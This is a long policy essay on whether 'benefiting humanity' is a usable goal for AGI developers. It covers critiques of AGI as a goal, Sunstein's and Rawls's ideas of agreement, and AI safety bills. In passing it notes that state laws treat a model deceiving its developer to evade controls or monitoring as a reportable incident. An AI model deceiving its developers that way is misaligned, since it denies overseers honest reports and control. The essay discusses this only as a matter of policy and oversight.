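Developers promise to benefit humanity by building AGI, and some critics think the trouble starts with the term "AGI". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence, like health, is a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. When we call someone intelligent, we say that they have certain abilities and that those abilities are worth having. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities matter. The paper sorts existing definitions by eight such choices.

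| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must AGI handle the physical world? | Yes, for instance by making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | No, mental tasks are enough |
| Must researchers be able to measure it? | Yes | No, it can include things like the combined intelligence of humanity |
| Does it matter how it works? | Yes, it needs human-like processes, perhaps even consciousness | No, only results matter |
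| Where do researchers test it? | Among other people or machines | Alone |
| What is intelligence for? | Achieving whatever goals one has | Also judging which goals are worth having |
| Which tasks count most? | Language | Logic and mathematics |
| Must it be general? | Yes | No |
| Does it copy psychologists' single factor for general intelligence? | Yes | No |

Economic definitions make the values easiest to see. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) describes a similar test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes for a job if an employer hires it without realising that it is an AI, and "transformative AI" arrives when an AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. Unpaid work, such as looking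 after one's own father at home, does not count under that test.

But people who define AGI differently don't necessarily want different things from it. Someone may choose a measurable definition because it is easier to test. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors say that many of these choices are differences of emphasis. People who disagree about much else can also settle on one definition. Hendrycks's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. They agreed on how to measure AGI, which is easier than agreeing on what it should be for.

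The conflict is more serious when definitions reflect what people are trying to build. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes a tension between people who want to engineer a high-performance tool and people who want to understand and recreate the human mind. Both groups call their goal AGI, but a tool that worked nothing like a mind would satisfy only the first.

### Three of the six traps

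Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, conclude that AGI is a poor goal for the field and name six traps that keep researchers from choosing good goals. Three are bad science, treating political choices as purely technical, and excluding communities and experts from setting the goals. The other three, which the paper calls the Illusion of Consensus, the Goal Lottery and Generality Debt, apply especially well to the promise to benefit humanity. All six traps exist elsewhere in AI research, but the authors think talk of AGI makes each one worse.

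The Illusion of Consensus is the mistake of assuming that people share a goal because they use the same word for it. In January 2025, at a White House event announcing new data centres, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son told President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon". When Hendrix (2025) asked about the remark for *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper that describes this illusion, wondered what people thought he was talking about. An investor picturing automated offices and a patient picturing a cure could both have applauded.

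The paper objects to hiding disagreement, not to disagreement itself. People have never agreed on exactly what privacy means, and the paper cites an argument that this is useful because it lets the idea adapt as technology changes. But the phrase "benefit humanity" can hide a lot of disagreement. *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) compares phrases from several codes of ethics. In one, superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization", which at its weakest only means that no single state or organization can keep all the benefits. Another uses the phrase "as many people as possible", and how many people that includes depends on what is possible.

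A phrase can influence decisions even if nobody has settled what it means. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses spoke of curing cancer and tackling climate change and senators took up the theme. The study concludes that this shared belief in enormous benefits served to justify almost any harm.

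In a Goal Lottery, a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives, without good enough scientific, engineering or social reasons. The paper's main example is OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. A company that needs revenue has an incentive to aim for work that pays, but a treatment for a disease of the very poor could do far more good than a better advertising tool and still earn less. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that the financial test in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft may have created a similar problem by rewarding the companies for postponing AGI or keeping its definition ambiguous.

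Still, a goal that people adopted for bad reasons can turn out to be a good one. The Goal Lottery itself says that deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips suited to it happened to be available, after researchers had neglected it for decades for reasons that proved mistaken. The paper gives a reason to ask developers to justify their goal, but it can't show that they have no justification.

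Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, the shortcuts in software that save time now but create more work later. Developers take on this debt when they put off deciding what a system should do by making it general. In Mitchell's example, they train a model on newspapers, social media posts, NSYNC fan fiction and pictures of cats, and call the result general without examining the data. They then find it hard to predict how the model will behave.

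The same thing happens with social decisions. Saying that AGI will help farmers in Malawi because it will be general puts off working out whether they will have electricity, a connection and advice in their own language. Eryk Salvaggio, another co-author, told Hendrix that some people expect to ask an AGI how to solve climate change. He worries that this would replace the debate through which a democracy makes such choices. This seems to me the hardest of the three traps for developers to answer, because promising to benefit everyone can put off almost any question about who benefits and how.

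### Specific goals, and a broad one in reserve

The 2025 paper recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them. The field now puts most of its computing power into AGI, and the paper recommends spreading it more evenly across different goals. Mitchell advises policymakers to ask what the technology should be useful for, and what evidence would show that it is. For example, someone could check whether a system helps people who cannot speak to hold a conversation at normal speed.

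This is good advice for a single project but harder to apply to the whole field. Suppose a ministry has enough computing power for cancer research or flood forecasting, but not both. Both goals are specific, but that doesn't help the ministry choose between them. It has to compare them by a broader standard, and human benefit is the obvious candidate.

The paper seems to recognize this. It accepts that collective action on something like the climate crisis might need a strong consensus, and it offers "supporting and benefiting human beings" as a fallback in case AI researchers insist on a unifying goal. That goal is as broad as OpenAI's mission, so if the mission creates an illusion of consensus, the fallback probably would too.

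The first of their two replies is that researchers already have good methods for finding out whether a technology meets the needs of its users or patients. This is true, but the methods work only after somebody has decided whose needs to study. A trial can show that an AI tutor raises test scores in Boston, but not whether the money should have gone to schools in Malawi.

The other reply is that fair procedures could settle such questions. On this view, everyone affected should be able to question, deliberate and dissent, and to hold decision-makers to account. The 2024 paper adds that this need not mean a referendum on every question, since elected representatives and citizens' assemblies can handle many of them. As an example of how hard inclusion is, it notes that developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of a summary for policymakers by the UN's climate panel. AI has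 no global body with even that panel's standing to decide what benefits humanity.

People can share some aims without agreeing on how to rank all of them. Two countries at war, for example, may both want a cure for cancer. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues from wars and trade disputes that humanity has no single coherent objective, and so no procedure could find one.

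I think the demand for evidence and legitimacy makes the fallback partly defensible. Trials and consent help make "health" a workable aim, and procedures for establishing evidence and legitimacy could do the same for human benefit, though the aim would depend mostly on these procedures and most of them do not exist yet. The fallback also has an advantage over OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, because it leaves open whether AGI is a good way to benefit people.

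### Doubting the goal and doubting that it can be built

Critics of AGI often doubt both that it is a good thing to aim for and that anyone can build it. The 2025 paper quotes a description of AGI as "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes", and Fletcher and Vu Khan mention commentators who deny that anyone will ever reach it. But someone can hold one doubt without the other. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) draws on evolutionary biology to question whether general intelligence is valuable at all, without relying on AGI being impossible. It calls on research programmes and funders to explain why they think general intelligence is valuable, and argues that if they can't, the fear of being left behind in the race to AGI has a questionable basis.

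The doubt that AGI can be built is weaker now than when Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were writing in January 2025. François Chollet's ARC benchmark was still unsolved then. Since then, GPT-6 Astra, helped by software that preserved its reasoning, has come close to a perfect score on a later version, and an AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Early in 2026, four academics had already argued in Nature that existing systems were generally intelligent. Philosophers raised objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. That may be a good reason to deny that a machine thinks, but it doesn't help someone whose job the machine can do.

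If we define AGI by what a system can do, it is no longer reasonable to dismiss it as a fantasy, although today's systems are still unreliable on long tasks and lack abilities that some definitions require. General models have also become very useful at tasks that nobody set as specific goals in advance, which weakens the 2025 paper's warning that vague ideas of generality lead to bad engineering.

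None of this shows that AGI is a good goal, but it makes the question more urgent, because a vague purpose does more harm when someone is close to achieving it.

### Two developers who agree

Imagine two developers, Ash and Birch, who both sincerely promise to benefit humanity. Each has a general model that could speed up medical progress enough to prevent ten million deaths a year. Ash wants to release its model now, sell it to whoever can pay, and let falling prices bring it to everyone else. Birch wants to wait five years so it can make its model safer and arrange for poor and rich countries to get it at the same time.

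Suppose that releasing either model now carries a 2% risk of killing everyone, and that five years of work would cut this to 0.1%. Waiting would cause 50 million deaths, but in a world of 8.2 billion people it would also reduce expected deaths in a catastrophe from 164 million to about 8 million, so Birch's plan saves more lives. If Ash instead puts the present risk at 0.5%, waiting prevents only about 33 million expected deaths, fewer than the 50 million it causes, and Ash's plan looks better. The two companies can share a purpose and a method and still reach opposite conclusions because they estimate the present risk differently. The plans break even at a present risk of about 0.7%, and nobody can currently measure such risks that precisely.

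Better evidence might eventually settle that disagreement, but not the others. If Birch also counts the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent, waiting looks better even if the risk of one is much lower. Ash might reply that people who are dying now have a stronger claim than people who may never exist. They also disagree about whether it is acceptable for rich patients to be cured first if that gets the cure to poor patients sooner.

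Statements from real developers also leave room for this disagreement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that AGI's benefits outweigh its risks "provided appropriate precautionary measures are taken", and that never building it would mean giving up those benefits. Ash and Birch could both accept this and still disagree about which precautions are appropriate. Altman wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. Ash would probably think this benefits humanity, while Birch might think it spreads the danger.

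The phrase does rule some things out. Neither company may hide a life-saving invention to protect its business, as the Chamberlens did. Nor may either build its model to help one government dominate the others, or out of curiosity while knowing that people will be worse off. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's version rules out a little more, because it requires that people actually benefit, not just have the opportunity to. Ash could not meet that standard with a product that most of the world is never able to afford.

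But they also allow inventors to earn more than other people, and leave open how much everyone else is owed and how they should receive it. They treat controlling risks, and people's right to a say in how a technology is governed, as separate questions. So even a careful account of benefiting humanity does not settle who should get the technology first, how long to wait, what risk is acceptable or who should decide. If a regulator told Ash and Birch to benefit humanity, both would reply that they already do.

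## The view that rules can be agreed without agreeing on ends

Requiring Ash and Birch to report every serious accident to the government within three days would change what both companies do, whereas telling them to benefit humanity would not. To follow the reporting rule, neither company would have to change its mind about how long the world should wait for a cure. Many people who work on AI policy hope to govern AI largely through rules like this. They draw on two ideas, one from law and one from political philosophy, which sound alike but have different requirements.

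### Agreement on the rule, silence on the reason

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) asked how law is possible among people who disagree about basic values. He answered that they reach incompletely theorized agreements, in which they settle on a result and a modest reason for it and leave out the deeper theory. For example, people can all support the same law protecting endangered species, some because they think we have duties to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might contain a medicine.

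People can agree at different levels of generality without sharing a complete theory. They may agree on a grand principle, such as racial equality, but disagree about affirmative action. Agreement on "benefiting humanity" is similar, because it leaves most of the specifics unsettled. They may also agree on something in the middle, such as that a government may restrict speech only when there is a clear and present danger, while disagreeing about why and about which speeches that covers. Sunstein is most interested in agreement on particular outcomes. Two people can accept that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense, and that Jones broke it, without having much of a theory of punishment.

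His best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to crime rates. So the commission gave up on both theories, started from the average sentences judges had passed before, and gave specific reasons where it departed from them.

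Sunstein sees several advantages in this. Busy people can get through their work, and a rule that doesn't rest on a grand theory is easier to change when opinions change. People who lose are also more willing to accept the result, because they "lose a decision, but not the world".

He doesn't claim that such agreements are always good. The commission may have copied ignorance or prejudice from the old sentences. He also designed the account mainly for judges, who have little time and no democratic mandate to impose a philosophy. He says legislatures face no similar taboo against large theories about the good and the right, and that such theories helped drive the women's movement and the New Deal. Most AI rules will come from legislatures, so his argument better supports the claim that they can avoid debating what AI is for than the claim that they should.

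### Each party's own moral grounds

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Christian might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, while a follower of John Stuart Mill might support it because people live better when they choose for themselves. Rawls held that the principles themselves must not depend on either doctrine.

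Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, or truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other because neither could win, and either side had reason to stop tolerating the other once it could win. In an overlapping consensus, people who become more powerful still have their own moral reasons to keep to the principles. Rawls thought a truce could slowly turn into a consensus as people who had grown up with toleration came to value it.

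Sunstein notes that he is interested in people who disagree about principles but can agree on a case, while Rawls is interested in people who disagree about cases but can agree on principles. The difference in what they require of the parties matters more for AI. A company that supports a reporting law only because it expects a stricter one otherwise could arguably join an agreement of Sunstein's kind. But it would not be part of Rawls's overlapping consensus, and we should expect it to lobby for repeal once the stricter law stopped being a threat.

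Iason Gabriel applied Rawls's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that AI designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse, rather than trying to find the one true morality and build it in, since others could reasonably reject it. One method he considered was finding an overlapping consensus across cultures. He thought human rights were a promising candidate because scholars have found support for them in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought.

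Gabriel asked which values an AI system should follow, which is a question about how the system should behave more than about what AI is for. But the method also applies to rules for developers, provided that each party really has moral grounds for accepting them.

### An alliance of near-term and long-term worriers

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They were worried about a split between researchers who focused on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who focused on what much more capable systems might do later. If the two camps quarrelled in public, policymakers might treat them as competing interest groups and listen to neither.

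They proposed that the camps set their argument aside when two conditions hold. The disagreement has to be intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because people lack the time to try, and both sides have to want to solve the same urgent practical problem. Disinformation is one of their examples. Someone worried about the next election and someone worried about whether society will be able to think clearly in fifty years can both support measures against AI-generated falsehoods. They also suggested norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, and protection from opaque systems that shape what people believe.

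Their historical evidence is suggestive at best. They credit a united community of scientists with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and blame a public feud for a missed chance to shape policy on nanotechnology. These cases suggest that experts have more influence when united, but not that they can safely leave their reasons unexamined. The two camps also started with a lot in common, since both wanted responsible AI. Agreement is harder between someone who wants superintelligence soon and someone who never wants it.

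Stix and Maas warn that an agreement that leaves out the reasons for it can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out which future cases it covers. It is also a stopgap, and if the two sides settle quickly on one policy, they may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another. A badly drafted agreement may contain only phrases like "responsible AI development". They call this the worst of both worlds, because people stop debating principles and still get no usable policy. They recommend keeping to concrete measures, such as certification with named safety tests. They acknowledge that others may contest their judgement that AI policy is urgent and the deeper dispute intractable.

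### Two precedents

Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a product of this kind of agreement. A United Nations commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt drafted it in 1947 and 1948, and its members came from communist, liberal, Muslim, Christian and Confucian backgrounds. The delegates reached agreement partly by leaving justifications out of the text. Brazil's delegation wanted the first article to say that human beings are created in the image of God. The Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, objected that other civilisations did not share this belief, and Brazil withdrew the proposal. The delegates also dropped a phrase saying that people are endowed with reason "by nature", which some had read as a claim about where rights come from. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a parallel UNESCO inquiry, reported that people with violently opposed ideologies agreed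 on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, from the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Declaration was not legally binding, and when states began turning it into binding law, their disagreements returned. In 1952 the Assembly decided to split the work into one treaty on civil and political rights and another on economic, social and cultural rights. The treaties were not finished until 1966 and came into force ten years later. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second. States that had agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on its purpose could later ratify only the treaty they preferred.

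The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was binding from the start, and its parties reached agreement by trading commitments. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted few other countries to have the bomb. Many countries without it wanted assurance that their neighbours would not get it, and some mainly wanted nuclear energy. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and are promised help in developing it, and the nuclear powers undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

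The treaty is closer to Rawls's truce than to his consensus, but it has lasted for more than half a century and has about 190 parties. Inspections help because a state doesn't have to trust its neighbour's motives if it can check the neighbour's reactors. The treaty also shows the drawbacks such a bargain can have. It recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a device before 1967, which privileges the five countries that built weapons early. Those five have still not disarmed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

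States agreed to non-binding terms in one case and paid each other to accept binding ones in the other. If AI rules bind developers and nobody is paid to accept them, the rules need to place little burden on nearly everybody.

### Reports and published frameworks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come close to that. Both require the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, and to report serious incidents to the state. California's law took effect in January 2026 and generally gives developers 15 days to report, while New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that incidents under the state laws include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, as well as actual deaths, injuries and loss of property.

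Suppose a model deceives its developer in this way. An investor who wants AI for economic growth wants the flaw found before it loses a bank money and drives away the industry's customers. A general who wants AI for defence wants to know whether the systems he buys will obey orders. Someone who thinks nobody should build these systems wants an official record of how often they misbehave. They don't have to agree on what AI is for, and none of their purposes depends on whether the deadline is three days or fifteen.

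People seem to support such rules for different reasons. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government had turned against state regulation and international meetings had shifted from safety to investment. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many others went further in a September 2026 letter to the Senate, asking for binding standards and mandatory audits (ARI, 2026). The signatories include Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also give different reasons in their endorsements (Capitol Releases). One group praises it for preserving American leadership in AI, while the head of another likes that it would create a competitive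 market in independent safety checks.

However, the drafters of SB 53 made it easier to accept by leaving things out. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer mostly decides what the framework contains.

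Even here, people's ends affect the details. FPF compares the state laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, whose definition of an incident leaves out models that deceive their developers. An investor might not mind that omission, but for someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, a clause covering such deception could be the most valuable one in the law.

### A limit on speed

The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, is a harder test of this view. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge it the strongest of three serious federal proposals. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards for models, and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, could also require developers to keep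 to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The three sponsors give different reasons for supporting the bill in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs says that no industry gets to police itself. Celeste Maloy, the Republican, likes that the rules are clear and leave Utah room to make its own. Don Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings, and hopes for an age of responsible innovation. This looks like an incompletely theorized agreement, but none of them mentions a limit on speed, the part of the bill that would most need such an agreement.

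Such a limit is different because people with different ends want different numbers and care a great deal about which is chosen. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a related law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Suppose a developer would otherwise produce a new generation every four months, and any wait adds to this. In three years it would produce about nine generations with no wait, eight with a 14-day wait, and five with a 90-day wait.

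A patient whose disease the seventh generation might cure has good reason to care which of these Congress chooses, as does a general who thinks China will not wait, or someone who wants the number to be zero. Ash and Birch could both report an incident within three days, but no single pace would satisfy them both.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he moved from biology to AI because he thought it would be the most effective way to speed up medicine, including for diseases that had affected his family. He still supports a limit on speed because he thinks the risks depend on how people build AI. People with almost any purpose can reason like this, which gives them grounds to agree that some limit should be possible. This reasoning doesn't determine how tight the limit should be, because that depends on how much delay they would accept for how much safety.

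Congress might pass the power anyway by leaving the number to CAISI. Sunstein observes that legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what that means. Officials could then hardly avoid choosing between ends. They might try the sentencing commission's solution and cap growth at the average of recent years, which would rule out acceleration without naming an ideal speed. But developers set the recent pace while racing each other, and people who think it was already too fast would not regard it as neutral.

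The nuclear treaty suggests another option, compensating the people who lose. For example, a government that slowed work on general models could spend more on specialised medical ones. Patients might accept that more readily than people who want superintelligence for its own sake would. There is little evidence so far that a speed limit can win broad support. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

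### Shallow, fragile and good for incumbents

Critics can say that such agreements are shallow, and the ARI letter supports this criticism. Its signatories write that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding standards, and they call their own list of demands a minimum. Defenders can reply that a limited rule may be a start, since American politicians went from arguing about disclosure in 2025 to drafting powers to block models in 2026. The disclosure laws did not prevent these stronger proposals, but they probably did little to bring them about. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities.

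A shallow agreement is more dangerous when it leaves disputes about facts unresolved as well as disputes about values. Stix and Maas would let researchers set aside scientific disputes they cannot settle in time. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that policymakers need scientific consensus and that there is no established process for reaching it on AI. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to borrow methods from the UN's climate panel, which ties its words for uncertainty to numerical likelihoods and records dissent instead of forcing agreement. The two proposals are compatible. People can agree on a reporting rule without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. But Ash and Birch disagreed about speed because they estimated that likelihood differently, so a limit on speed needs much better shared evidence than a reporting rule does.

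Agreements without shared ends can also break down. Bullock calls the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework proposed up to that point, yet thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. People who agreed on safety frameworks disagreed about who should be allowed to write stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act lost some common ground too, since the Republican who co-led the original version is not formally on the revised one. Defenders can reply that agreements on ends break down as well, and that a rule is easier to fix than a shared belief. Planning for problems also helps. The nuclear treaty has inspections, and it required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which they did indefinitely in 1995. An AI law could similarly set a date for reconsidering its terms.

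The objection that these agreements favour whoever is already building is harder to answer. While people set aside the question of what AI is for, developers keep answering it through what they build. They can also propose compromises that suit them. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill among lawmakers. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The draft thus sets the threshold for intervention at almost the same figures that California uses to define the catastrophes a developer's framework has to address. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft reads like business interests winning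 out over safety, and that it could forestall stronger laws later.

The best reply is that requiring agreement about ends first would favour developers even more, because they would keep building without rules while everyone else debated. Both state laws also put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, so the companies furthest ahead bear most of the burden. This is a good argument for passing reporting laws now, but a much weaker answer to someone who thinks nobody should build these machines. The laws give her an official record of the companies' misbehaviour, which in California is an anonymised annual summary, but don't stop the companies from building.

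## Choosing a direction together or leaving it to users

A developer can report every accident on time and still build something most people don't want. Some people see this as the main gap in AI policy and think societies should decide what the most capable systems are for before anyone builds them. Others would leave that decision to users. They expect people to use AI for thousands of different ends, as they use electricity, and they think a government that chose one end for everybody would get it wrong or become oppressive.

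### A prohibition with two conditions

The best-known call for a collective decision is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Scientists and public figures, including the political strategist Steve Bannon, called for the ban in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

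The condition about science sets a limit, as a safety test does for a new aircraft. The condition about the public goes further. Even if every expert agreed that a superintelligence would do exactly what its owners told it to do, the public could still refuse to have one built, perhaps because people didn't want machines to make their work pointless. The signatories' stated concerns include economic obsolescence and the loss of dignity, and a machine that its owners fully controlled could cause both.

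In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the complaint behind this condition. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". But the signatories don't agree on a direction. The actor Stephen Fry objects to a power that people could neither understand nor control, while another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, objects to companies that want to "make zillions of dollars serving ads". The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the proposal only demands adequate safety measures and isn't a ban in the usual sense. So the most prominent text in favour of choosing a direction is itself an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the signatories agree on a limit.

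The limit is also somewhat unclear. The statement describes superintelligence as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement says "most". A developer could reach one of these thresholds well before the other.

### Tools in place of a general mind

Many signatories say what they would rather have. Hardin quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants powerful tools that cure diseases but not autonomous machines smarter than people, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" to get AI's benefits.

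Specialised tools let a society decide on each purpose of AI separately. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but can't write propaganda or run a call centre, so someone who wants new medicines can support it without also accepting automated offices. Buyers of a general model, by contrast, get the abilities they dislike along with the ones they want.

Specialised tools may also be safer. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* argues that even a well-aligned AGI would be dangerous, because general intelligence may be the only survival strategy in biology that has led a species to threaten its own existence. A single species is weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper also mentions sabre-toothed cats, whose specialised teeth became a liability when large prey grew scarce, so its biological evidence doesn't clearly favour specialists.

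### Technology as something societies choose

The idea that the public should help set a technology's direction is older than the current argument about AI. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten said that regulators usually ask about a technology's risks but seldom ask why researchers are developing it, who will benefit and what the alternatives are. They proposed that researchers anticipate what might follow from their work, include the public, examine their own assumptions, and change course in response to what they learn.

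Their main case is a British project called SPICE, whose review they were involved in. In 2011 its researchers planned to fly a balloon a kilometre above the ground and spray water from it through a hose. The spray was harmless, but the team wanted to learn how to spread particles in the stratosphere to cool the planet. Their funder required them to satisfy a review panel before the test. The panel was content with safety and legal compliance, but wanted more work on where the research might lead and what the public thought of it. The funder postponed the test, and the team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. A rule that covered only safety would have allowed the test, because the objections that stopped it were about where the research was heading and who stood to gain.

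In *Power and Progress* (2023), Simon Johnson and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who signed the superintelligence statement, argue more broadly that the same scientific knowledge can lead to machines that replace workers or machines that give them new tasks. Higher productivity doesn't ensure higher wages, because employers hire according to what one more worker would add. Suppose software lets a call centre handle the same number of calls with 20 people instead of 100. Each remaining worker handles five times as many calls, but a twenty-first might add nothing, so the company may have no reason to hire one or raise pay.

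According to Acemoglu and Johnson, real wages in Britain barely rose for decades early in the Industrial Revolution. Workers gained much more later, when new industries needed them for new tasks and they had won the right to unionise and vote. The direction a technology takes depends largely on the vision of the people with the power to develop it, so Acemoglu and Johnson want others to have more of that power. They also propose taxing digital advertising, subsidising technology that makes workers more useful, and ending tax rules that favour machines over employees.

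Advocates of a common direction think that limits alone let whoever builds first decide what AI is for. Suppose one company, Ash, is building a general model to replace office staff, while another, Birch, is building one that helps nurses do more of what doctors do. Both follow every safety rule, and Ash finishes first. Hospitals buy its model, reorganise around it and train fewer nurses. By the time Birch's product is ready, there are few nurses left to use it. Only Ash and its customers decided that medicine should go this way.

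Many first movers lose their lead, and hospitals can change suppliers, so the argument is strongest where early choices are hard to reverse. It applies most strongly to superintelligence, since the first such system might be able to prevent anyone from building a different one.

### Order without a common end

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that the lack of a common purpose was one of the main achievements of modern societies. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he argues that small groups once kept the peace by pursuing the same goals, which made people with other goals their enemies. Barter changed this because two people who want different things can trade and both gain, without either approving of what the other does with the goods. A printer can help both a church and a society of atheists by selling them paper, even if he disagrees with one of them. People who trade need only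 rules about who owns what and how ownership changes hands.

In *Kinds of Order in Society*, an essay from the 1960s, Hayek (1981) distinguishes two ways of producing order. In an organisation, such as a company or an army, somebody arranges people according to a plan. A spontaneous order forms when people follow general rules and adapt to circumstances that only they know. He compares this to growing a crystal. A chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms but can't place each molecule. In the same way, a government that keeps to general rules can have a far more complex economy than it could design, but it must give up control of the details.

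This argument is mostly about knowledge. Hayek says that much of what we rely on is a by-product of other people exploring in directions we wouldn't have taken ourselves. In AI, for example, the chips that revived deep learning came from the video games industry, and a committee choosing worthy purposes for computing would probably not have given better video games a high priority.

He concludes that policy should provide a "multi-purpose instrument", which may never be the best one for today's circumstances but will cope with the widest range of future ones. He was writing about rules rather than machines, but his reasoning also counters the case for specialised tools. A society that doesn't know what problems it will face in 2040 has reason to want a tool it can use on any of them.

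Hayek also feared what a government would have to do to pursue a single purpose. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that central direction of an economy presupposes a comprehensive code of values that everybody shares. Since people don't share one, planners have to impose theirs. He also thought that planners greatly increase power when they gather it from scattered private hands to serve a single plan. He didn't oppose foresight, and in an extract published by PBS, he describes the dispute as one about how best to plan, not whether to.

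### AI as electricity

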